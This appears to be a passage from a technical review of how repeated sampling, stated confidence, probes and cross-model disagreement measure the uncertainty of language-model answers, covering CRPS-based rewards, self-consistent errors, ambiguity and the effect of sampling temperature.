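On the running-time task, Park and colleagues also recorded how often the truth lay between the smallest and largest of the 12 answers sampled in training. Distribution-Aware Reward raised this share from 37.7% to 53.6%. Both shares are well below the 85% expected under the exchangeability assumption. If the truth were exchangeable with the answers, it would be equally likely to take any of the 13 places in the sorted list, and 11 of those 13 places lie between the smallest and largest answers.

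### How a reward for single answers can suppress spread

The squared-error reward produced a smaller standard deviation than supervised fine-tuning on all five tasks, although the two models had similar errors. For lipophilicity, the standard deviation fell by a factor of nearly four while the error stayed at 0.82.

The reason is in the reward. Let X be one sampled answer and Y the true value, which may vary among inputs that look alike to the model. Write m for the mean of Y. If X and Y are independent, the expected squared error of one answer is

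$$E[(X-Y)^2] = E[(X-m)^2] + \text{Var}(Y)$$

The model can't affect the last term. The first term is zero only if every answer equals m, so the best strategy is to give the same answer every time.

Suppose the truth is equally likely to be 20 or 40. A model that always answers 30 is never right, and its answers have a standard deviation of zero. Its expected squared error is 100. A model that answers 20 half the time and 40 half the time matches the true probabilities exactly, but its expected squared error is 200, so the first model gets the higher reward.

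Distribution-Aware Reward avoids this by using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a long-established measure of how well a predicted distribution fits an observed number. For K sampled answers and a true value y, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|X_i-y| - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i<j}|X_i-X_j|$$

A lower CRPS is better. The first term is the average distance between the answers and the truth. The second adds up the distances between all pairs of answers and, for large K, is close to half their average. Subtracting it offsets the first term's penalty for spread-out answers. With a single answer, the CRPS is the absolute error. The expected CRPS is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the true one.

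In the example with 20 and 40, when K is large, the model that always answers 30 has an expected CRPS of 10 − 0 = 10. The model that divides its answers between 20 and 40 is also 10 away from the truth on average, but its answers are 10 apart on average, so its expected CRPS is 10 − 10/2 = 5. Lower CRPS is better, so the second model now ranks first, which reverses the earlier ranking.

The training method also needs a reward for each answer, so Park and colleagues remove one answer at a time and measure how much worse the CRPS becomes. Their example has a true value of 5 and answers of 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of all three is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89. It rises to 1.25 without the 8, to 1.25 without the 4, and to 1.00 without the 3. The 8 gets the same reward as the 4 because it is the only answer above the true value, although it would score worst under the squared-error reward.

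A molecule has only one solubility, so a model that always gave the correct value would get a CRPS of zero, the lowest possible. Spread improves the score only when the model is uncertain which value is correct.

Distribution-Aware Reward achieved the best CRPS on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, running time, supervised fine-tuning did better (0.307 against 0.339) because the spread under Distribution-Aware Reward had become too narrow for a few hard cases. When Park and colleagues left out the worst 2% of cases, Distribution-Aware Reward did better there too. So even a method designed to preserve spread can make a model overconfident on hard inputs, where a warning would matter most.

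### Reading the spread from a model's internal state

Some evidence suggests that the standard deviation of a handful of samples is not mostly an accident of which tokens came up. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether the distribution of a model's numerical answers can be predicted before it generates the first digit.

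In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers and sampled 100 continuations of each at temperature 1.0. They then trained probes, small networks that predict a property of the model's output from its hidden states (internal activations). One probe predicted the order of magnitude and value of the mean answer. Another predicted seven quantiles of the sampled answers, where a quantile is the value below which a given share of the answers falls. The difference between the 25% and 75% quantiles is the interquartile range, a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extreme answers than the standard deviation.

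The interquartile range predicted by the probe closely followed that of the sampled answers. On artificial data, the probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the sampled answers, depending on the scale of the numbers. The width of the output distribution is therefore largely determined, and can be estimated, before the model writes anything.

However, these coverage figures measure how often the intervals contain the model's own answers, not the true next value in the sequence. An interval that contains 90% of the sampled answers could still miss the true value every time. The quantile experiment therefore does not test whether larger spread goes with larger error, or whether the size of the spread matches the size of the error. It shows that the spread is a real property of the model's response to an input, which is necessary but not sufficient for the spread to be informative.

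Piskorz and colleagues compared point predictions with the true values. The mean of 100 samples had a mean squared error of 0.0555, compared with 0.0668 for the greedy answer, so sampling was useful for accuracy even without using the spread. The probe for the mean had an error of 0.0562, about the same as averaging 20 to 25 samples.

If spread proves useful, a probe that reads the model's hidden states could estimate it in a single pass instead of by repeated sampling. But this requires access to those states and a new probe for each model, and probes work less well on data unlike their training data. On real-world data such as airline passenger numbers, coverage of the sampled answers was 88.5% when the probe's training data included the same collections. It fell to 82.1% on unseen collections and to 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial data.

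### Disagreement between grades

Standard deviation is harder to justify for marks on student work, because a step from 0 to 1 may not represent the same improvement as a step from 2 to 3. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* rules out arithmetic on grades for this reason and mostly treats them as categories.

Entropy doesn't measure how far apart the grades are. Suppose a model grades two students' answers five times each, giving the first 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and the second 0, 0, 0, 3, 3. Both sets split three to two, so both have an entropy of 0.67, but their standard deviations are 0.55 and 1.64. The larger standard deviation reflects that the second student might have either failed or earned full marks.

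The benchmark covers 14 sets of student answers in essay writing, science and the teaching of mathematics, marked on scales from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Fourteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded 60 to 150 answers from each set, five times per answer, using three styles of prompt. Human graders supplied the correct marks.

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* compares 14 uncertainty scores. Four use only the grades: entropy, the share of grades that differ from the most common one, the gap between the two most common grades, and the number of distinct grades. The other ten compare the wording or meaning of the outputs, including the model's written reasons. The main results are average ranks, where 1 is best and 14 is worst:

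| Uncertainty score | Average rank by AUROC | Average rank by size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the grades | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Share outside the most common grade | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Gap between the two most common grades | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Number of distinct grades | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Best score based on the text | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The second column uses the concordance index, which extends AUROC to errors of different sizes. It is the probability that, of two graded answers, the one with the larger error has the higher uncertainty score. Like AUROC, it tests ordering, and the benchmark does not test calibration. The index also relies on some of the arithmetic that the benchmark rejects, since it counts a grade two points off as worse than a grade one point off.

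Ranks show which score did better but not by how much, so the first-place entropy score might be only slightly better than the next, or not very good. The ranks also varied considerably with the question being graded. In a closer look at two models, the grade-based scores did better for StableLM 2 1.6B, the weakest grader, but the text-based scores did better for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. According to the benchmark, this is because stronger models give more coherent explanations, which makes differences between the explanations more meaningful. It recommends using the grades alone for weak models and considering the text once accuracy is reasonably high.

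The standard deviation of a model's grades doesn't reflect its reasons for them. If a strong model gives the same grade five times, the standard deviation is zero, even though its explanations may still differ.

### Agreement on short answers

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measured what they call answer instability, the entropy of five answers sampled at temperature 0.7. They used 130 prompts: 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a formal requirement, such as writing a sentence without digits. Four models answered each prompt, giving 520 cases, and the most common answer counted as the model's response. The experiment tests only how well instability ranks these cases by likelihood of error.

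The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made few errors, so its figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.77.

Nearly all the information came from whether the five answers agreed:

| Five sampled answers | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one different | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

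Disagreement was a strong sign of error, since answers were more than six times as likely to be wrong when the five samples disagreed as when they all agreed. Answering only when all five agreed would have raised accuracy from about 81% to 90.5% but left 19% of the prompts unanswered.

Agreement was less reassuring, because 40 of the 101 errors occurred when the model gave the same wrong answer all five times. Classifying cases only as stable or unstable, as in the table, gives an AUROC of 0.76 over all 520 cases. Ranking the 99 unstable cases perfectly would raise it to only 0.78, because the 40 repeated errors would still tie with 381 correct answers. More samples would expose some of these repeated errors, but not those where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all five samples in about a third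 of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The same limit applies to the standard deviation, which is zero whenever the answers are identical. The measures differ when the answers vary, because the standard deviation also reflects how far apart the answers are.

AUROC was 0.96 for the formal instructions, but only 0.68 for mathematics and 0.66 for multiple choice. For the instructions, the recorded "answer" was whether the output passed an automatic check of the requirement, and the same check determined whether the output was correct. Anyone who can compute that uncertainty score can therefore discard the outputs that failed. The lower figures are a better guide to questions whose answers are hard to check.

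Arana and colleagues also describe their score as competitive with semantic entropy, which normally groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. On these tasks, they instead standardised the format of the answers and grouped exact matches. They acknowledge that this makes the two scores functionally equivalent, so the similar results are little evidence of how the scores would compare on questions with free-text answers.

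### Agreement and stated confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so each sample takes a lot of compute. The spread between responses may also reflect less of the model's uncertainty, because a single response might include several possible answers before settling on one.

Del and colleagues studied this with three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 sets of questions. They compared three confidence scores. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Stated confidence is the number from 0 to 100 that the model reports with its answer, averaged over the samples that give the most common answer. The combined score is the plain average of the two, after rescaling stated confidence to run from 0 to 1. For each question they generated ten samples and repeatedly drew smaller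 sets from them to see how the results changed with K. They measured ordering, using AUROC:

| Subject group | Stated confidence, K = 1 | Stated confidence, K = 8 | Agreement, K = 2 | Agreement, K = 8 | Combined, K = 2 | Combined, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
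| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Agreement improved steadily with more samples but still performed worse than stated confidence on average. The combined score was much better, and with two samples it beat either score alone with eight. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both scores contributed.

Part of this gain probably comes from breaking ties. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions tie, and stated confidence can separate them. But the combined score still did better at K = 8, when ties are less common, which suggests that the two scores also carry different information. Their rankings of the questions differed most at small K and in mathematics, where combining them helped most.

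With eight samples, four of the 17 sets were exceptions to the averages. Agreement was better than stated confidence on law, physics, engineering and problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In law, agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence scored 0.594. The AIME set has only 60 problems, so its result is imprecise.

Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For a similar number of generated tokens, agreement between repeated answers predicted correctness markedly less well with long reasoning. This fits the idea that a reasoning model resolves some of its uncertainty before it answers, so its repeated answers vary less.

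These experiments don't measure standard deviation directly, but for questions with only two possible answers, it contains the same information as agreement, the share p of answers that match the most common one. Coding the answers as 0 and 1 gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, apart from the choice of divisor. This falls as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so the two scores put the questions in the same order of uncertainty. With more options, or with numerical ratings, the two rankings can differ.

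### Intervals that models state themselves

A researcher can ask a model directly for a range instead of sampling it repeatedly. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using FermiEval, a benchmark of rough estimation problems from a school science competition. One problem is to estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers are powers of ten (here, 10¹³), so the model only has to get the order of magnitude right.

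In one study, small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered 500 questions with intervals meant to contain the truth 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% of the time. This tests the calibration of the widths the models state, not the spread of their answers. On average, the 99% intervals contained the truth only 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the truth 63% of the time when it was asked for 90%, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%, so asking for more certainty had almost no effect on coverage.

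For GPT-4o mini, Epstein and colleagues could also build intervals from token probabilities. They asked the model for only the exponent, took its probabilities for the first token, and collected the most probable values until their total probability passed the target. The interval ran from the smallest of these values to the largest.

| Intended coverage | Interval stated by the model | Interval from token probabilities |
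|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model's output distribution was therefore considerably wider than its stated intervals, and closer to the right width. This is encouraging for sampling, because repeated one-token answers at temperature 1.0 would be draws from much the same distribution. The evidence is still indirect, since Epstein and colleagues describe how to build intervals from repeated samples but did not run the experiment because of its cost. The two prompts also differed. The model could reason briefly before stating an interval, but had to give the exponent immediately when its output distribution was measured.

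A very wide interval will contain almost any value, so higher coverage is not always better. Epstein and colleagues therefore used the Winkler score, which adds the width of an interval to a penalty for missing the truth, so lower scores are better. For an intended coverage of 1 − α, the penalty is 2/α times the distance by which the interval misses, so the same miss is penalised ten times as heavily at 99% as at 90%. Token probabilities improved the score from 55.6 to 52.7 at 95% and from 237.6 to 191.0 at 99%. At 90% they worsened it from 27.9 to 33.3, even though coverage rose from 63% to 85%.

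Epstein and colleagues corrected the stated intervals using a set of questions with known answers. They measured how far the truth fell outside each interval, found the distance that covered the desired share of cases, and widened every new interval by that amount at both ends. This method, a form of conformal prediction, brought coverage close to the intended level for all the models. But widening every interval equally leaves their ranking by width unchanged, so it can't help identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

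Epstein and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence arises because each response draws on only part of the model's full distribution, and that part varies between responses. A single stated interval would then be too narrow, but the variation between intervals from repeated requests would show the missing width. They prove that, if this hypothesis holds, appropriately chosen quantiles of many stated lower and upper limits converge on the limits of the full distribution. Their experiments don't test this prediction.

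## Why can a model repeat the same wrong answer?

If a model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer, its sampled answers agree, so their standard deviation is close to zero and the question ranks among those the model appears most certain about. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. In the bias–variance split, such an error has large bias and almost no variance.

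Tan and colleagues suspect that these repeated errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that later training introduces, but they did not test either explanation. Some training rewards also directly narrow the spread of a model's answers, as the squared-error reward did.

Models can make systematic errors when they estimate numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 rough estimation problems. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and split them into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varied between answers. For the median model, the shared part made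 up 90.6% of the error variance.

The spread captures only the other 9.4%, so the typical error of a single answer was at least three times the standard deviation. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. The pull towards middling numbers explained only about 17% of the common part, so most of that part came from mistakes about particular questions. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which keeps answers close together, so the shares would differ at other temperatures.

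### How often errors repeat, and which detectors miss them

Tan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error only if the model's greedy answer and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning. This test is strict, but the low temperature makes repetition more likely. If a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 82% at a temperature of 1.0 and a single rival has the other 18%, the wrong answer's probability rises to 95% at 0.5, and it passes the test about half the time.

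Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, were tested on trivia and school science questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models. Self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, were about as common or slightly more common. Checking whether samples agree therefore catches a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

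To see which detectors could find these errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models. Both had the same numbers of right and wrong answers, but the wrong answers in one set were all self-consistent, while those in the other all varied. They tested four kinds of detector:

- The average log-probability of the answer's tokens.
- The probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true.
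- Semantic entropy, over ten sampled answers grouped by meaning.
- A probe, trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is right.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models and both sets of questions. It also includes the cross-model probe, which Tan and colleagues proposed as a remedy.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
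|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's check of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy's performance collapses partly because the test selects errors on which the samples agree. Standard deviation would do no better. If every wrong answer has a spread of zero, it can at best tie with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If 80% of the right answers also have zero spread, AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The other three detectors' drops in performance are more informative because none of them compares samples.

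The cross-model probe passes the question and the first model's answer to a second model, then trains another probe on the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The idea came from a comparison in which Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

Some of the gain may come from extra knowledge in the second model. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, while adding the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's hidden states. Unlike repeated sampling, the method also needs labelled examples for training.

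More recent models still make confident errors on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per case, from graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On the science questions, self-consistency was high in 77% of results, and 48% of those high-consistency results were wrong.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

An alternative to sampling is to train the model to predict whether it will be right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) gave ten fairly small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families this training to find out what models learn from it.

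They used multiple-choice questions, which allow exact measurement without sampling. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency rescales the entropy of its probabilities over the M options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{entropy}}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that puts 97% of the probability on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

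The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Yax and colleagues held back whole topics for testing, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. They added small modules and a linear probe to each model and trained them to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-back topics. Some of this gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking the model for a percentage.

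On held-back medical topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Despite its correlation with accuracy, this confidence was often high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's actual accuracy was often lower.

Yax and colleagues subtracted confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy, so a negative difference means confidence follows consistency more closely. On held-back academic and medical topics, the average difference was −0.12. On arithmetic it was +0.27, but the held-back topic, easy multiplication, was similar to the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic faced academic and medical questions, the difference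 was −0.14. Across individual questions too, confidence was closer to accuracy when the training set contained similar questions, and closer to consistency when it did not.

The final layer of a network largely determines its output probabilities, so a probe there might only measure how consistent the answers are. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still tracked consistency, but it tracked accuracy far less well.

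Their explanation is that a model can learn falsehoods in its training text as firmly as truths, so its internal state may look the same for both. The probes of Tan and colleagues suggest that the states sometimes differ. Even when trained on a different question set, the probes scored 0.75 on self-consistent errors, well above chance. However, they were trained on many labelled examples of such errors, and they read the model's state after it had answered. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude, much as Yax and colleagues do, that existing methods for detecting false outputs detect consistency rather than correctness.

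### Adding disagreement between models

The main way to address this problem is to compare the model's answers with those of other models, which may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues combine this comparison with a measure of variation within one model, which is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between its answers. They define total uncertainty as 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those from the whole set of models. Cross-model disagreement is total uncertainty minus within-model variation.

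If a model gives the same answer every time, its within-model variation is zero. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.4 to the answers from the set, disagreement and total uncertainty are both 0.6, so the answer no longer looks certain.

On trivia questions, using answers from different models worked far better than drawing more samples from one model. Averaged over five models, AUROC was 0.74 with five samples from the model itself, 0.77 with 20, and 0.89 with one answer from each of five models. Across ten tasks, the largest average gains were 0.15 on questions that require combining several documents, 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on translation. Each task had only 100 prompts, so the individual figures are imprecise.

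Adding disagreement with other models can also make the score worse. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on school mathematics, and adding disagreement lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. When a weaker model disagrees with a stronger one, the weaker model is often wrong. The method also worked less well where many different answers were acceptable, as in summarisation.

A second model can be useful even if it is no stronger than the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes scores computed from a single pass of the answer through a second model. How well the scores worked was unrelated to the gap in ability between the two models on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but a stronger second model helped on open-ended trivia.

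### When different models share an error

Cross-model disagreement misses any error that the models share, which is more likely if they learned from similar text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of a set of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

$$\Pr(\text{both accept a false claim}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

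If two models each accept 20% of the false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 only lowers it to 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar result in practice with 15 models, using probes to read from each model's internal state whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using a second model from a different developer is therefore weak protection against shared errors.

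Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. If the models' errors are of similar size, the earlier formula for correlated answers implies that the standard deviation is about 31% of the typical error within one model and 64% across models, ignoring any overall bias. The spread between models would then be a much better warning of error, though it would still understate the error. Averaging answers from five similarly accurate models reduced the error by only 6.6% compared with averaging the same number of answers from one of them, and no mixture beat the most accurate model.

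The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found was much lower, but it came from one pair of models answering in free text, which allows more wrong answers than multiple choice does. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

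The problem may be worse in better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten models acting as judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The dependence between judges was stronger among accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. Ding also found that models from different providers shared confident errors more often than chance would predict.

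Different models can agree because they share an interpretation that people reject. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classified students' difficulties in 100 examples from mathematics tutoring. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models but 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus.

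### Varied answers without ignorance

The opposite failure occurs when answers vary although the model has learned the subject. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another had several, and the third left out information needed to identify its subject. One question with several right answers asked for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that has learned both names may give each half the time, which is the greatest variation possible between two answers.

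The study compared 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. It rated each score by how much the remaining answers improve when the most uncertain ones are rejected, where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect. The last column mixes questions that have one right answer with ambiguous questions, where the right response is to ask for clarification.

| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
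|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

On average, all 16 uncertainty scores did worse in both harder settings, but for different reasons. When a question had several right answers, correct responses got higher uncertainty scores, so they looked like errors. When a question was ambiguous, the models almost never asked for clarification and usually settled on one reading, so their answers were consistent and had lower uncertainty than ordinary errors. The scores also did worse in these settings in a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

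An ambiguous question can therefore produce a large spread, as in the earlier example of the population of Paris, or almost none. A model that always gives the figure for the city has no spread, but its answer is wrong for someone who meant the metropolitan area. If the model alternates between readings, the standard deviation can be very large even when every answer is valid. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) mentions a question about a number of levels to which both 256 and 21 are valid answers. Two answers of 256 and three of 21 have a standard deviation of 129.

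One remedy is to test the question separately from the answers. In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a question such as "Who played Spiderman?" 20 times, then measure how much the versions differ in meaning. They argue that variation in the answers reflects the model's own limitations only after ambiguity has been ruled out, and their method is not meant to cover confident errors. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) also recommends measuring ambiguity from the plausible interpretations of a question, because the answers can be misleading about it.

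*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* reports that uncertainty scores predicted errors better, across models and datasets, when combined with a label for whether the question was ambiguous. Predicted labels often worked as well as the true ones.

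## How much does the standard deviation depend on temperature, sample count and the answer scale?

The standard deviation of repeated answers depends on both the question and how the researcher collects the answers. Temperature, the number of samples and the answer scale can each substantially change the standard deviation, as well as which of two questions looks more uncertain.

### The arithmetic of temperature

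Temperature divides the model's raw scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, give the formula for the probability of token t as

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}}$$

where $z_t$ is the token's raw score and τ is the temperature. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

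$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\tau}$$

Temperature therefore divides the log-odds between any two tokens.

Suppose a model rates a statement either 0 or 100, writes the rating as a single token, and gives 100 a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, which is odds of 9 to 1. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds to 81 to 1 and raises the probability to 81/82, or 0.988. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, which reduces the odds to their square root, 3 to 1, and lowers the probability to 0.75. If p is the probability of a rating of 100, the standard deviation is $100\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

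| Temperature | Probability of a rating of 100 | Standard deviation | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 11 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 0.975 | 16 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.940 | 24 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.900 | 30 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.750 | 43 | 6% |

The model's raw scores are the same in every row, so the change in standard deviation doesn't reflect a change in the model. The average rating changes too, falling from 99 at a temperature of 0.5 to 75 at 2.

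Default temperatures differ between tools, so researchers who never change the setting can still end up in different rows of this table. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) lists three defaults: 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, and 1.0 in the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic.

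Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their total probability to reach p. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95. At a temperature of 0.6, the rating of 100 in the example has a probability of 0.975, so software that applies the temperature first would discard the other rating and the standard deviation would be zero. If the software applies top-p first, the probability of 100 is still 0.9, which is below 0.95, so it would keep both ratings and the standard deviation would be 16.

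Temperature can change the order of questions ranked by standard deviation, unless every question has the same two possible answers. In that case it changes only the size of the spread. Suppose the model is equally likely to rate one statement 40 or 60. Changing the temperature keeps the two ratings equally likely, so the standard deviation is always 10. At temperature 1, the model rates a second statement 100 with probability 0.98 and 0 with probability 0.02, which gives a standard deviation of 14. At temperature 0.5 that falls to 2, so the second statement now ranks as less uncertain than the first. Such reversals can change AUROC.

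These calculations apply when the answer is a single token. If the model reasons before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so its effect on the final rating is much harder to predict.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, compared its main experiments, run at a temperature of 0.7, with runs at zero. Sampling at 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scorings, depending on the model. The models' average severity changed by at most 9 points in 1,000. The standard deviation of a model's repeated essay scores can therefore result mostly from the chosen temperature, even when temperature hardly affects the average score.

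Temperature has little effect on the standard deviation when one answer has nearly all the probability. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model sampled at a temperature of 1.0 rated people's ability after reading sentences containing "only" or "even". With "only", it gave the maximum rating every time, while human participants' ratings varied.

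Lowering the temperature may also turn variance between repeated answers into variance between questions, or bias the average, according to an argument by Miller recounted in *GYROval* (2026). In one illustration, the model's probability of answering "true" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true–false questions, which gives a variance between questions of 1/12. At temperature zero, half the probabilities become 0 and half become 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found something similar when Qwen and Gemma models compared pairs of answers. At lower temperatures, their verdicts on a given prompt became more repeatable, but differences between prompts grew.

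### Which temperature is most informative?

At temperature zero the standard deviation is almost zero, and at a very high temperature it mostly reflects the randomness that the temperature adds. The best temperature lies in between and has to be found by experiment. It seems to depend on both the model and the questions.

*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 7 billion to 40 billion parameters on four sets of questions, two on general knowledge, one on biology and one on school mathematics. It drew five answers per question and measured how well several uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, separated right answers from wrong ones. For Falcon-40B, the scores worked best at a temperature of 0.6 on trivia and 0.3 on mathematics. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, they worked best at 1.0 on the same trivia questions.

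Their remedy is to draw K temperatures at random from a chosen range, generate one answer at each, and compute the usual uncertainty score from all K answers. In the experiments, they drew five temperatures without replacement from a list of five (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0), so every question got the same temperatures in a random order.

Cecere and colleagues compared Monte Carlo Temperature with an "oracle", the fixed temperature that performed best on the test questions. On average, Monte Carlo Temperature fell short of the oracle by 3.77%. A single temperature chosen for its performance on other models and datasets fell short by 5.34%, and a randomly chosen one by 5.85%. The differences between Monte Carlo Temperature and the oracle were not statistically significant, but each test used at most 1,000 questions, so this is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

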